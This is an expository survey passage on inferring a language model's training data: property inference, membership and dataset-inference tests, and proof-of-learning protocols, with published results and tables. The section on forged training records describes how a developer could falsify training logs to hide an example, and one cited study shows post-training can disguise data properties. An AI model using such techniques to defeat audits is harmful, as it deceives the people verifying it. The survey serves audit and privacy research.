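An outsider may do better to ask about proportions in the training data than about single texts. Distribution inference, also called property inference, tries to estimate a statistic of the training data from the model, such as the share of documents about virology. This suits the claim that a filter depleted a category, since that is a claim about proportions.

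Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define it as a game. Both players know a common pool of data and two ways of transforming it. The trainer secretly picks one transformation, samples a dataset from the result and trains a model. The other player examines the model and guesses which transformation the trainer used. For a topic filter, one transformation would leave the pool alone and the other would remove virology. The guesser's score is

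advantage = | P(guess "filtered" | filtered) − P(guess "filtered" | not filtered) |

The second term is the false positive rate, so a guesser who cries "filtered" every time has an advantage of zero.

The definition makes clear what the outsider must bring to the game, namely two specific candidate datasets, or at least good samples of them.

Suri and Evans also note that earlier work had mostly compared very different datasets, and often succeeded only when one of the proportions was 0% or 100%. A thorough topic filter pushes a subject's share towards zero, which helps detection. But if virology made up only half a percent of the web to begin with, the filtered and unfiltered datasets are still very similar, which makes detection harder.

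Results on language models are recent, and they concern fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small specialised dataset. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, setting the share of female patients to 30%, 50% or 70%. They then tried to recover that share in several ways:

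- asking the model outright
- generating thousands of conversations from prompts like "Hi, Chatdoctor, I have a medical question" and counting the female patients
- comparing word frequencies in the output with those of "shadow models", which the researchers had trained themselves on datasets with known shares

The table gives the average errors for Llama 3, in percentage points, at true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%.

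| Method | Model trained on whole conversations | Model trained only on the doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 18.0, 4.0, 16.2 | 14.3, 4.9, 19.9 |
| Generating and counting | 0.6, 1.3, 1.3 | 23.6, 5.8, 14.0 |
| Word frequencies | 2.5, 3.3, 5.8 | 8.3, 7.3, 10.7 |

Counting patients' genders in the model's output works well when the model was trained to predict the whole conversation, as it would be in pretraining. It fails when the model was trained to predict only the answers, because patients usually reveal their gender in the question. Before any fine-tuning, 62.6% of the patients Llama 3 generated were female, and the researchers think this earlier tendency still affects the output.

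Errors on pretraining data should be expected to exceed one point. These researchers knew what kind of document they were looking for and could write a prompt to match, whereas a pretraining corpus contains every kind of document. The word-frequency method also needed about 35 shadow models, which is feasible for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. It was less accurate when the shadow models came from a different base model than the target, with errors for models trained only on answers rising from about 7 points to about 20 at true shares of 30% and 70%.

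The same study contains a real example of the inverse problem. Childbirth came up in 10.6% of the original conversations, but in only 0.28% of those generated by Llama 3 before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had suppressed a culturally sensitive subject. One reason to doubt this is that the errors they report for Pythia, a family of base models trained on a public dataset called the Pile, imply a share of about 0.75%, and Pythia had no safety training. Perhaps the shares are low because people with questions about childbirth don't open with "I have a medical question".

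Later training can also disguise the data. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used standard post-training methods to push the apparent share of female patients towards 50% without changing the original training data. On prompts that the method had not trained on, one version raised the counting method's error from 4.2 to 11.7 points. Some traces survived, such as a strong correlation between the word "her" and the true share. The paper presents this as a privacy defence but acknowledges that a developer could use it to hide demographic biases that ought to be public. A developer could presumably hide a filter's effects in the same way, deliberately or by accident.

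### Forged training records

So far the outsider has had only the model. A developer could also hand over training records, and if the virology notes don't appear in them, that seems to be good evidence that the model was never trained on the notes.

In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer keeps a log of the model's weights at successive training steps and the batch of examples used at each one. A verifier picks some steps, repeats them, and checks that the resulting weights match the log within a small tolerance.

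In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that a developer can hide a training example by falsifying the training log, which they call forging. Each training step changes the weights by an average over a batch, and a different batch can have almost the same average. For each batch that contains the example, the developer can draw many batches that don't and log whichever one gives the closest result. The logged weights stay the same, but the example no longer appears in the record. The researchers conclude that neither the final weights nor the log can prove an example's absence, so somebody has to audit the training procedure itself.

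Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, forged logs that would let a developer deny having used a given training image. They succeeded for at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method did not work for outliers, presumably because nothing else in the data could replace them.

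Two replies suggest that forging is harder than this. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same step. Every step they sampled met these conditions, including steps that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The disagreement is largely about whether producing almost the same weights should count as forging.

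Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, think that demanding an exact match is unrealistic. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so an honest developer's log may not match exactly on different hardware. They compared the size of these honest errors with the errors that forging leaves. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the forging errors were at least 10,000 times larger in two common number formats and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a less precise format. A verifier who knows the normal size of rounding errors would notice the difference. But when the forger replaced a single example in a batch of 100, under bfloat16, the errors were sometimes no larger than honest ones.

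Forging is therefore a bigger threat to claims about one text than to claims about a filter. The strict blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of documents. A developer who trained without it and later claimed to have used it would have to replace about 84 documents in a typical batch of 1,000, at every training step. Suliman and colleagues found that forging gets rapidly worse as the share of replaced examples grows. The forged batches might also look odd as a group, which is why *The Measure of Deception* (2025) suggests running statistical tests on them. However, the largest model in Suliman and colleagues' experiments had under 6 million parameters, so it is unclear how well forging would work for models thousands of times larger.

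### What honest records would add

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, a family of protocols in which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. The developer commits in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the data, which leaves much less freedom to pick convenient batches later. The verifier also uses the fact that models briefly overfit to data they have just trained on. If the training log places a document shortly before a saved checkpoint, that checkpoint should have a slightly lower loss on the document than it would without the recent exposure.

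Kuditipudi and colleagues use a related effect in a test that needs only the finished model and the order of its training data. They designed it for a developer who suspects someone else's model is a copy of their own. The tester takes a large random sample of the training texts, computes the model's log-likelihood for each, and checks whether texts used later in training tend to score higher.

Because the developer shuffled the data at random before training, an unrelated model has no systematic tendency to favour the later texts. The tester can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least this strong, without a comparison model. In effect, the tester reshuffles the order many times and counts how often a random order fits as well as the real one. The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be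 detected clearly with up to a million short passages.

The test has already revealed an error in the public record of a filtering step. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia models trained on the Pile and others trained on a version with duplicates removed. Its documentation lists pythia-2.8b-deduped among the models trained on the deduplicated version. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that this model's likelihoods follow the training order of the original Pile, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The model, which researchers often use to study training, was almost certainly not trained on the deduplicated data.

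They could show this because both datasets and both training orders are public. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who won't release their data disclose only part of the order, such as the sequence of the Wikipedia articles. That would be enough to confirm that the model trained on those articles, but not that it trained on nothing else, which a claim about a filter requires.

To confirm that every training document passed a given filter, a verifier needs a record of every batch, or a way to check the batches without reading them. Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory provide such a check, because they let a developer prove that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its inputs. The documents could therefore stay secret. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) formalises such proofs for training in general, and warns that off-the-shelf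 methods would take impractically long to generate them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies the idea to proving that a developer has removed data from a model, and adds defences against two known forging methods.

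## Tests for whether a single text was used in training

Developers rarely release training records, so an outsider usually has to judge whether a model trained on a particular page by how well it predicts the page's text. A reliable test would be very useful for studying filters, because the outsider could run it on thousands of pages and see which ones the developer kept. For ordinary web pages, though, the best tests do only a little better than guessing.

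### Four common scores

Membership tests differ mainly in how they score a text. In the earlier example, "The virus spreads through mosquitoes", the tokens had probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.04.

The simplest score is the loss, which is the average negative log-probability per token. Here it is 9.21 / 5, or 1.84. Training lowers a model's loss on the text it sees, so a low loss suggests membership. But the loss is also low on clichés, legal boilerplate and anything else that is easy to predict. Three other scores try to correct for this:

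- Zlib divides the loss by the number of bytes the text takes up after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. A page that repeats one line fifty times has a very low loss, but it also compresses to almost nothing, so its score stays fairly high.
- Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least likely k% of tokens and ignores the rest. The idea is that an unseen text probably contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability.
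- The reference score takes the target model's loss and subtracts the loss of a second model, preferably one that did not train on the text. If a sentence is easy for any model, the subtraction cancels that out.

The table applies all four to the mosquito sentence. The reference model is the second model from the earlier example, which gave "mosquitoes" a probability of 0.004. Researchers often set k to 20, but 20% of five tokens is just one token, so the table uses 40.

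| Score | Formula | Value | Membership is more likely if the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | −log p(x) / T | 1.84 | low |
| Zlib | loss / compressed bytes | 1.84 / 44 = 0.042 | low |
| Min-K% | mean log-probability of the lowest k% of tokens | (−3.22 − 2.30) / 2 = −2.76 | high |
| Reference | target's loss − reference model's loss | 1.84 − 2.30 = −0.46 | low |

None of these values means much alone. To choose a cut-off, the tester needs to know what members and non-members typically score.

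Newer scores are mostly refinements of these. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, subtract half the model's entropy from its loss. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

A low loss is unremarkable when the next word was almost certain. The model is more likely to have trained on the text if it gave the right word a high probability even though many other words were plausible.

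Ke and colleagues also showed that the scores do respond to training. They took GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model from 2021, and trained it further on 56 recent Wikipedia texts while holding back 55 similar ones. Beforehand, the average loss of the two groups differed by 0.04. The gap was 0.94 after eight passes and 2.6 after sixteen. By contrast, a model may process a web page in its pretraining corpus once among trillions of other tokens.

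### Benchmarks split by date

To test a score, researchers need texts whose membership they already know. WikiMIA, a benchmark from 2023, labelled texts by date. It treated Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members, assuming that models of the time had trained on the old pages and could not have trained on the new ones. Researchers reported AUCs of around 0.8 on benchmarks of this kind, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

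The labels were mostly right, but splitting by date introduces the distribution shift described earlier, because newer pages discuss newer events. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed this in 2024 with "blind" classifiers, which use only the words of a text and never query the model, so they can't detect membership. They can still learn that a page mentioning 2023 belongs to the newer group, and they did at least as well as the published tests.

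*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) avoided the date problem by drawing both groups from the same sources. Its benchmark, MIMIR, takes members from the training portion of the Pile and non-members from the held-out portion. On this matched data, most tests barely beat guessing.

More recent methods show the same drop. The entropy-adjusted score has an average AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on MIMIR's general web text, depending on model size. Its average across all seven kinds of text in MIMIR is higher, at 0.60, largely because it reaches 0.80 to 0.87 on GitHub code.

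MIMIR may somewhat understate how well these tests work. It discarded a candidate non-member only if more than 80% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data, so a text could count as unseen even though the model had trained on most of its phrases.

### OLMo-Detect

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-DETECT*, tried to fix the date and overlap problems. They used Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, because its developers had released the data for every stage of training. For their benchmark, they built the two groups separately for each of nine kinds of text, including web pages, academic papers and code from pretraining; maths problems and Stack Exchange posts from midtraining; and several sets of post-training data.

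1. They took candidate non-members from the same source as the training data, using either held-out files or the leftovers that the Olmo team had not used.
2. They kept a candidate only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared anywhere in the training data. The average overlap among the texts they kept was 5.3%.
3. They then chose members to resemble those non-members in vocabulary and, where the data allowed, in date and quality score. A program swapped texts in and out for up to ten million steps, mostly keeping the swaps that brought the groups closer together.
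4. Both groups had the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens, about 217,000 each.
5. As a check, they ran a blind classifier on each kind of text. Its AUC was always between 0.48 and 0.52, so the words alone gave away almost nothing.

Shi and colleagues ran 18 tests on four post-trained Olmo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Fifteen of the tests need no labelled examples. The table shows AUCs for three of these and for the fifteen as a group, averaged over the four models. Perplexity gives the same ranking as loss.

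| Test | Pretraining text | Midtraining text | Post-training text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Average of the fifteen | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest of these tests, had the best overall result, so several years of more elaborate methods have added little on matched data. The other three tests learn from texts that the tester already knows were or were not in the training data. The best of them also reached 0.68, but it fell to 0.61 on kinds of text missing from its labelled examples. An outsider who had confirmed which Wikipedia articles a model trained on could not expect a test built from those articles to work as well on virology notes.

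The tests worked better on larger models, but the improvement levelled off. The average AUC of the tests that need no labels rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters, then only to 0.61 at 32 billion. Most leading models are much bigger, but this trend gives little reason to think that size alone will make membership easy to detect.

The researchers also built a version of the benchmark without the matching, choosing members at random from the training data. Both versions used the same models and differed only in the choice of comparison texts. Every test's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of text they could compare, and the largest change was 0.42. On mathematical web pages, perplexity's AUC rose by 0.29, while zlib's fell from about 0.56 to about 0.25, meaning that it tended to rank non-members above members.

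### Pages on either side of a quality threshold

The web-page portion of OLMo-Detect comes unusually close to testing whether a filter's decision can be inferred from a model. Olmo 2's web text came from DCLM-Baseline. To make that dataset, its developers used a quality classifier to score the pages that remained after earlier steps and kept the top 10%, which put the threshold at 0.01811. Shi and colleagues took 150 rejected pages from just below that threshold, with an average score of 0.01809, and 150 accepted pages from just above it. The two groups were almost identical in quality, date and vocabulary, and differed mainly in whether the filter had let them into the training data.

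The AUC on these pages averaged 0.56 across all the tests, and 0.62 across the eight tests with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 on the benchmark. With so few pages, the margin of error for a single test is typically about 0.07 either way. Two smaller models from other developers, also trained on DCLM-Baseline, gave similar results.

An outsider studying an undisclosed filter would in some ways have a harder job than the researchers did. The accepted pages appeared an average of nine times each in the training data, which should have made them easier to detect than pages the model saw once. The researchers also knew the exact threshold and had removed rejected pages that overlapped heavily with the training data.

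However, all the Olmo 2 models in the study had been post-trained, which may have hidden some traces of the original web text. An outsider with access to a base model might do somewhat better.

Choosing pages further from the threshold would not solve the problem, because the larger difference in scores would mostly reflect the pages themselves. A well-written encyclopedia article and a page of spam would be easy to tell apart by loss even if the model had trained on both or neither. A fair comparison requires nearly identical pages, and their scores would not differ much.

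Topic filters make this worse because they separate texts by subject. If a developer removes virology and keeps botany, the members and non-members differ in vocabulary in much the same way as the unmatched groups in OLMo-Detect, where AUCs moved by up to 0.42. Borderline cases such as the virology lecture notes allow the fairest comparison, but an outsider must already know the filter quite well to find pages that it only just kept or removed.

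### Why maths problems were easier

Curated maths problems were far easier to detect than the other data in OLMo-Detect. On GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems, the eight better tests had an average AUC of 0.88, and zlib reached 0.99 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The AUCs were 0.90 and 0.74 on two other sets of curated maths problems, which the Olmo team had used in reinforcement learning.

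The mathematical subject matter doesn't explain the score of 0.74, because the same tests averaged only 0.61 on maths questions from Stack Exchange and 0.57 on mathematical web pages. Exact repetition doesn't explain it either, since each problem in the higher-scoring set appeared only 1.5 times on average, compared with nine times for the web pages. Timing explains at most part of the difference, because the Stack Exchange posts were also midtraining data.

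Two features of these datasets probably help. The problems follow a rigid format and had the closest vocabulary match of any data in the benchmark, so less of the variation in loss comes from the text itself. The Olmo team also used GSM8K's training problems twice, first in midtraining and then in reinforcement learning with worked examples placed before each problem, and a count of exact copies would miss the second use.

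Decontamination is the most promising kind of filter to check with single-text tests. If a developer says that it removed a set of maths problems from its training data, an outsider can compare the model's scores on those problems with its scores on new ones in the same format. A claim about filtering virology pages is much harder to check.

### Attacks that train many reference models

The weak results on web text could mean that the tests are too crude, or that there is little to find. Hayes and colleagues investigated this by running one of the strongest known attacks, LiRA, on a scale that nobody had attempted before with language models. It works like this:

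1. Collect a large pool of texts and train many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. Every text is then in the training data of about half the models.
2. For a given text, record the loss of each model that trained on it and of each model that did not. This gives two distributions.
3. Measure the target model's loss on the text and see which distribution fits it better.

This is a far better comparison than a single reference model provides, because it shows how hard the text is for models trained with it and for models trained without it. It also gives an estimate outsiders normally lack of how often a model that never saw the text would give the same score.

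The researchers trained over 4,000 models on subsets of C4 and used 128 reference models for each attack. They trained each target model on about 20 tokens per parameter, using each text once.

| Parameters in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

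No AUC reached 0.7, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 287 were not in it. For many individual texts, changing the random order of the training data could flip the attack's verdict.

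Repeating texts during training made them much easier to detect. When a 44-million-parameter model saw half as many texts twice each, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For another model, it rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the data. So the attack works when the model has retained something specific about a text, but one exposure often leaves too little to detect.

An attack with 128 reference models takes roughly 128 times as much compute as training the target. For the largest model in the study, this required training on about 2.6 trillion tokens. Repeating this for a leading commercial model is infeasible for any outsider, and probably for most developers.

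Using the attack to study a filter would also be circular, because the reference models must train on data like the target's, and the outsider would need to know the filter to assemble that data. If the developer removed virology text and the outsider's data still contains it, the reference models will predict it better than the target does, for reasons unrelated to the page being tested.

Hayes and colleagues present their results as an upper limit on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. For pages that appear once, the limit may be lower in current models, which train on much more text per parameter. The smallest Olmo 2 model was pretrained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in these experiments.

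### Fine-tuning a model to reconstruct a text

All the tests described so far leave the target model unchanged. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) instead trains it further, on the theory that its weights hold traces of the training data that its ordinary output does not show.

In one test, researchers split each candidate text into a beginning and an ending. They give the beginning to a copy of the model, which writes several continuations, and use reinforcement learning to reward the ones that share the most words or phrases with the real ending. After some rounds of training, they measure how closely the continuations match that ending. If the original model was trained on the text, the copy should learn to reconstruct the ending more easily.

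Rewarding the copy for the real ending could teach it the text, which would erase the difference between members and non-members. To limit this, the researchers compare each continuation with a pool that also contains endings from other texts, and reward the best match. A second version of the method gives the real ending more weight when ordinary loss-based scores suggest membership.

The highest result on pretraining data was an AUC of 0.92, for scientific papers that Olmo 3 had trained on. But the non-members in that test were papers from after the model's data cutoff, a flaw the test shares with WikiMIA. The older scores varied widely on the same papers, with AUCs of 0.71 for loss, 0.42 for zlib and 0.37 for a variant of Min-K%. This spread suggests that the dates were affecting the scores.

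A benchmark that pairs older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia articles gives a more trustworthy figure, because the pairing removes much of the difference in subject. On this benchmark, the method scored 0.61 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, compared with 0.51 for the Min-K% variant and 0.54 for sampling continuations without extra training. Reconstruction therefore seems to find something that the fixed scores miss. The result is still no better than the 0.62 on OLMo-Detect's web pages, although the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. The method also requires the full weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

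### What a "non-member" verdict is worth

Someone studying a filter mostly cares about non-members, the pages that may have been removed. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.62, as on the threshold pages, and the scores of members and non-members form two equally wide bell curves. The best cut-off then classifies about 59% of pages correctly. If a page had a 50% chance of being absent before the test, a "non-member" result raises that chance to about 59%.

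A "non-member" verdict is even weaker evidence of absence when the cut-off is set to allow fewer false positives, because the test then misses most members. On MIMIR's web text, with the largest model, the entropy-adjusted score detected 10.4% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. If a text has a 50% chance of being absent from the training data, a "non-member" verdict at this cut-off raises that to only about 51%.

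The odds are rarely even, though. Only 1.2% of the web documents that the Olmo 3 team started with reached pretraining, so before any test, a page picked at random from those documents has about a 98.8% chance of being absent from the training data. A "non-member" verdict from the 59% test raises that to just over 99%. The verdict is almost certain to be correct, but the outsider has learned very little from it.

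The verdicts become more useful when the outsider compares groups of pages. If half of a set of botany pages were in the training data, but a filter had removed every page in a similar set on virology, the test would classify 50% of the botany pages as members and only 41% of the virology pages. With a few hundred pages on each subject, a nine-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the test could produce the same difference without any filter if virology pages are harder for the model to predict. Adding more pages would then only make the mistaken conclusion look more certain.

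## Tests for whether a whole dataset was used in training

Dataset inference combines scores from many texts to decide whether a developer trained on a whole collection, such as an author's books or a forum's posts. This suits some filters better than testing single texts does, because blocking a domain removes every page on it. But the published methods test for signs that a developer used a dataset, while someone studying a filter usually wants to show that the developer left it out.

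### Why pooling helps

Suppose a tester has 500 suspect texts, which the developer may have trained on, and 500 comparison texts, which it did not. A membership score separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.55, which is nearly useless for judging any one text. Even if the score had nothing to do with membership, the AUC would differ a little from 0.5 by chance. For groups of m and n independent texts, the typical size of that chance difference, called the standard error, is

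√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.018, so an AUC of 0.55 is about 2.7 standard errors above the 0.5 expected by chance. Luck alone would produce a result that high about three times in 1,000. With only 50 texts in each group, the standard error would be 0.058, and the same AUC could easily be due to luck.

The calculation shows that the groups differ, but not why. If the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.55 means their averages are only 0.18 standard deviations apart. For example, the suspect texts might come from a forum's public pages and the comparison texts from its members-only board, where people use more slang. If the slang makes those posts slightly harder to predict, the AUC can reach 0.55 even if the developer trained on neither group. With 5,000 texts in each group, this misleading result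 would be 8.7 standard errors above chance.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced a false result of this kind in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They replaced the older pages in WikiMIA, the benchmark that splits Wikipedia pages by date, with Wikipedia text held out from the Pile. The Pythia models had trained on neither group, but Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7.

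The formula also requires the texts to be independent. Suppose each group consists of 25 passages from each of 20 long posts. Passages from the same post share a subject and a writer, so their scores may be correlated. Even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard error to about 0.034, which would put the result only 1.5 standard errors from chance.

### The four stages of LLM dataset inference

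Maini and colleagues designed their method for an author who suspects that a company trained on their books.

- Stage 0: The author gives a neutral third party the suspect texts and some comparison texts that the company cannot have seen. The third party splits each set into halves A and B.
- Stage 1: The third party runs the A halves through the model and computes 52 membership scores for every text, including perplexity, zlib and Min-K%.
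- Stage 2: A linear regression learns which combination of scores best separates the suspect texts, labelled 0, from the comparison texts, labelled 1.
- Stage 3: The third party applies that combination to the B halves and uses a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages.

The null hypothesis is that the company did not train on the suspect texts, in which case their average should be no lower than the comparison texts' average. The researchers reject it if the p-value is below 0.1. They repeat the procedure with ten random splits and combine the p-values fairly strictly, so ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just below the threshold.

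The second stage is necessary because no single score works for every dataset. For example, the scores that mattered were those based on small changes to the text for the Pile's Common Crawl pages, and perplexity for another of its web collections. But the regression will use any difference it finds, including one in style.

On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the test correctly detected the training data in all 20 subsets of the Pile, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts for each. Some p-values were below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the subsets, about 100 texts were enough. Detection was better for larger models and for models trained on the Pile without duplicates removed.

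To check for false positives, the researchers compared two halves of the held-out data in each subset, and no p-value fell below 0.1. However, 20 tests without a false positive are still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 14%.

### Finding a fair comparison set

The method requires comparison texts that come from the same distribution as the suspect texts and that the model has never seen. The Pile meets this condition because its creators held out text from each subset. Maini and colleagues suggest that authors could use their unpublished drafts, but this has the Harry Potter problem described earlier, in which publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Even with full access to the training data, Shi and colleagues could not find enough unseen text to compare with two of Olmo 2's post-training datasets.

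Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tried dataset inference under seemingly ideal conditions. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them. They then ran the test on two groups of unseen posts, treating one group as the suspect set. A classifier that used only the text could barely tell the groups apart, with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.59. The test still falsely indicated in all five runs that the model had trained on the suspect set, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

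The researchers attribute this to differences in subject between posts, which grew when they took more passages from each post. Treating passages from the same post as independent probably made the p-values too small. A tester should therefore take one passage from each of many posts.

Benchmarks have a similar problem. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) used the test portions of benchmarks as comparison texts for their training portions. The method correctly indicated that three Olmo 2 models had trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It also wrongly indicated that all three had trained on MMLU, a quiz covering many subjects, and DROP, a reading test. Across three methods and 25 models, only 201 of 335 outcomes were correct.

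To avoid the problem, *STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes that publishers rewrite each document several times with different watermarks, publish one version and keep the others private. If a model predicts the published versions better than the private ones on average, it was probably trained on them.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a test that needs no comparison texts. It checks whether a model gives a benchmark's questions a higher probability in their published order than in shuffled orders. If the published order was arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file would favour that order only by chance, so the tester can guarantee a limit on the false positive rate. But the test works only if the model was trained on the questions in that order, and it doesn't suit forum threads, because replies have a natural order.

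### Synthetic comparison texts

Zhao and colleagues designed a test for people who have no unseen texts to compare against. They cut the suspect documents into short passages and fine-tuned a generator, Meta's Llama 3 8B, on some of them. The generator then read the beginning of each remaining passage and wrote a new ending. The real endings served as the suspect texts and the generated endings as the comparison texts.

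Real and invented endings differ in style, so the researchers trained two classifiers to tell them apart, one using only the text and the other also using the target model's membership scores. If the scores improve the classification, the model probably trained on the real endings. The scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 (p = 0.01) on blog posts the model had trained on, but only from 0.538 to 0.539 on unseen posts.

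The method also gave the right answer for all 16 Pile subsets in the study, on both training and held-out text, using a p-value cut-off of 0.05. However, four of the held-out sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the cut-off of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

Zarzecki and colleagues independently tested the method on four Pile subsets and four sizes of Pythia, along with the original method and one called CoDeC. CoDeC measures whether a model predicts a text better when first given another text from the same dataset, on the theory that the extra text helps less if the model was already trained on that dataset.

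| Method | Training sets detected | Held-out sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2,000 texts per set | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Synthetic comparison texts, 2,000 texts per set | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Synthetic comparison texts, generator trained on nearly the whole subset | 7 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The generator trained on 2,000 texts produced such unconvincing endings that a text-only classifier distinguished them from real ones with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, so the membership scores could add little. A large forum might have enough text to train a better generator, but most single authors would not.

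CoDeC could not distinguish training text from held-out text of the same kind. This limitation matters less when testing for a filter that would have removed the whole source. But similar text from other sites could also raise the score, so a high score wouldn't show that the source was in the training data.

### Tests that need only the model's replies

All of the tests described so far need token probabilities, and most also need a separate set of comparison texts. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) need neither in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*. They take five open models that did not train on the suspect dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They then select the questions for which fine-tuning moved every model's answer much closer to the dataset's own answer. They put these questions to the suspect model and check whether each reply is more like those of the fine-tuned copies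 or the originals. The suspect model is judged to have trained on the dataset if its replies are more like those of the copies on most questions.

The method gave the right answer in all 160 tests, which covered four datasets with 40 suspect models each. In a harder version, the suspect models had trained on one half of a dataset and were tested for training on the other half. This version produced five false positives in 100 tests, all on two of the datasets. Adding more reference models corrected some of these errors but left fewer usable questions.

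The method has two weaknesses as a test for filters. First, the datasets consisted of instructions and answers for fine-tuning, and the researchers' own suspect models trained on them three or four times. A forum page in pretraining has no set question and answer, and the model may have seen it only once. Second, the test makes errors when a model has trained on only part of a dataset. For every dataset, it missed some of the models trained on a random half, up to three in ten. A model trained on a forum after a filter had removed half of it would be a similar case.

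*Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CatShift, a test based on the assumption that fine-tuning changes a model's output more when the model has already trained on the data. The tester fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset in question, compares its completions of other passages before and after, and repeats this with a dataset that the model has never seen.

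On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, CatShift ranked training data above held-out data with an AUC of 0.979. It detected 95% of the training sets at a false positive rate of 5%. At the preset p-value cut-off of 0.1, it found only 15 of 22 training sets, with no false positives. A looser cut-off would have found more, but the researchers could choose one only because they already knew which datasets were used in training.

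They also ran CatShift on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, at an estimated cost of $156 per dataset. The p-value was 0.00006 for books known to be in the training data and 0.71 for books known to be absent. CatShift works without token probabilities, but it needs permission to fine-tune the model and still requires a fair set of unseen texts. The researchers warn that the signal may be weaker when a dataset, such as a widely quoted forum, overlaps with other training data.

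### A test on the model's internal activity

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, looks for traces of benchmark questions in a model's internal activity. At each layer, Braun uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to try to separate suspect questions from unseen ones. Since the probe can also use differences in style, Braun subtracts a baseline, which is how well it separates two groups of unseen questions. The test statistic is how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, because the overall level of accuracy proved misleading. In simulations, a version based on that level had a false positive rate from 3% to 99%, depending on how many text features the tester controlled for.

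In simulations, the corrected test had false positive rates of 3% to 8%, against a target of 5%. It detected an effect at least 80% of the time when the probe's accuracy rose by one or two percentage points from the first layer to the layer where it peaked. The test also requires the tester to stop if the two sets of text are too different. On WikiMIA, a classifier could tell the sets apart with about 86% accuracy without using the model, so Braun gave no verdict.

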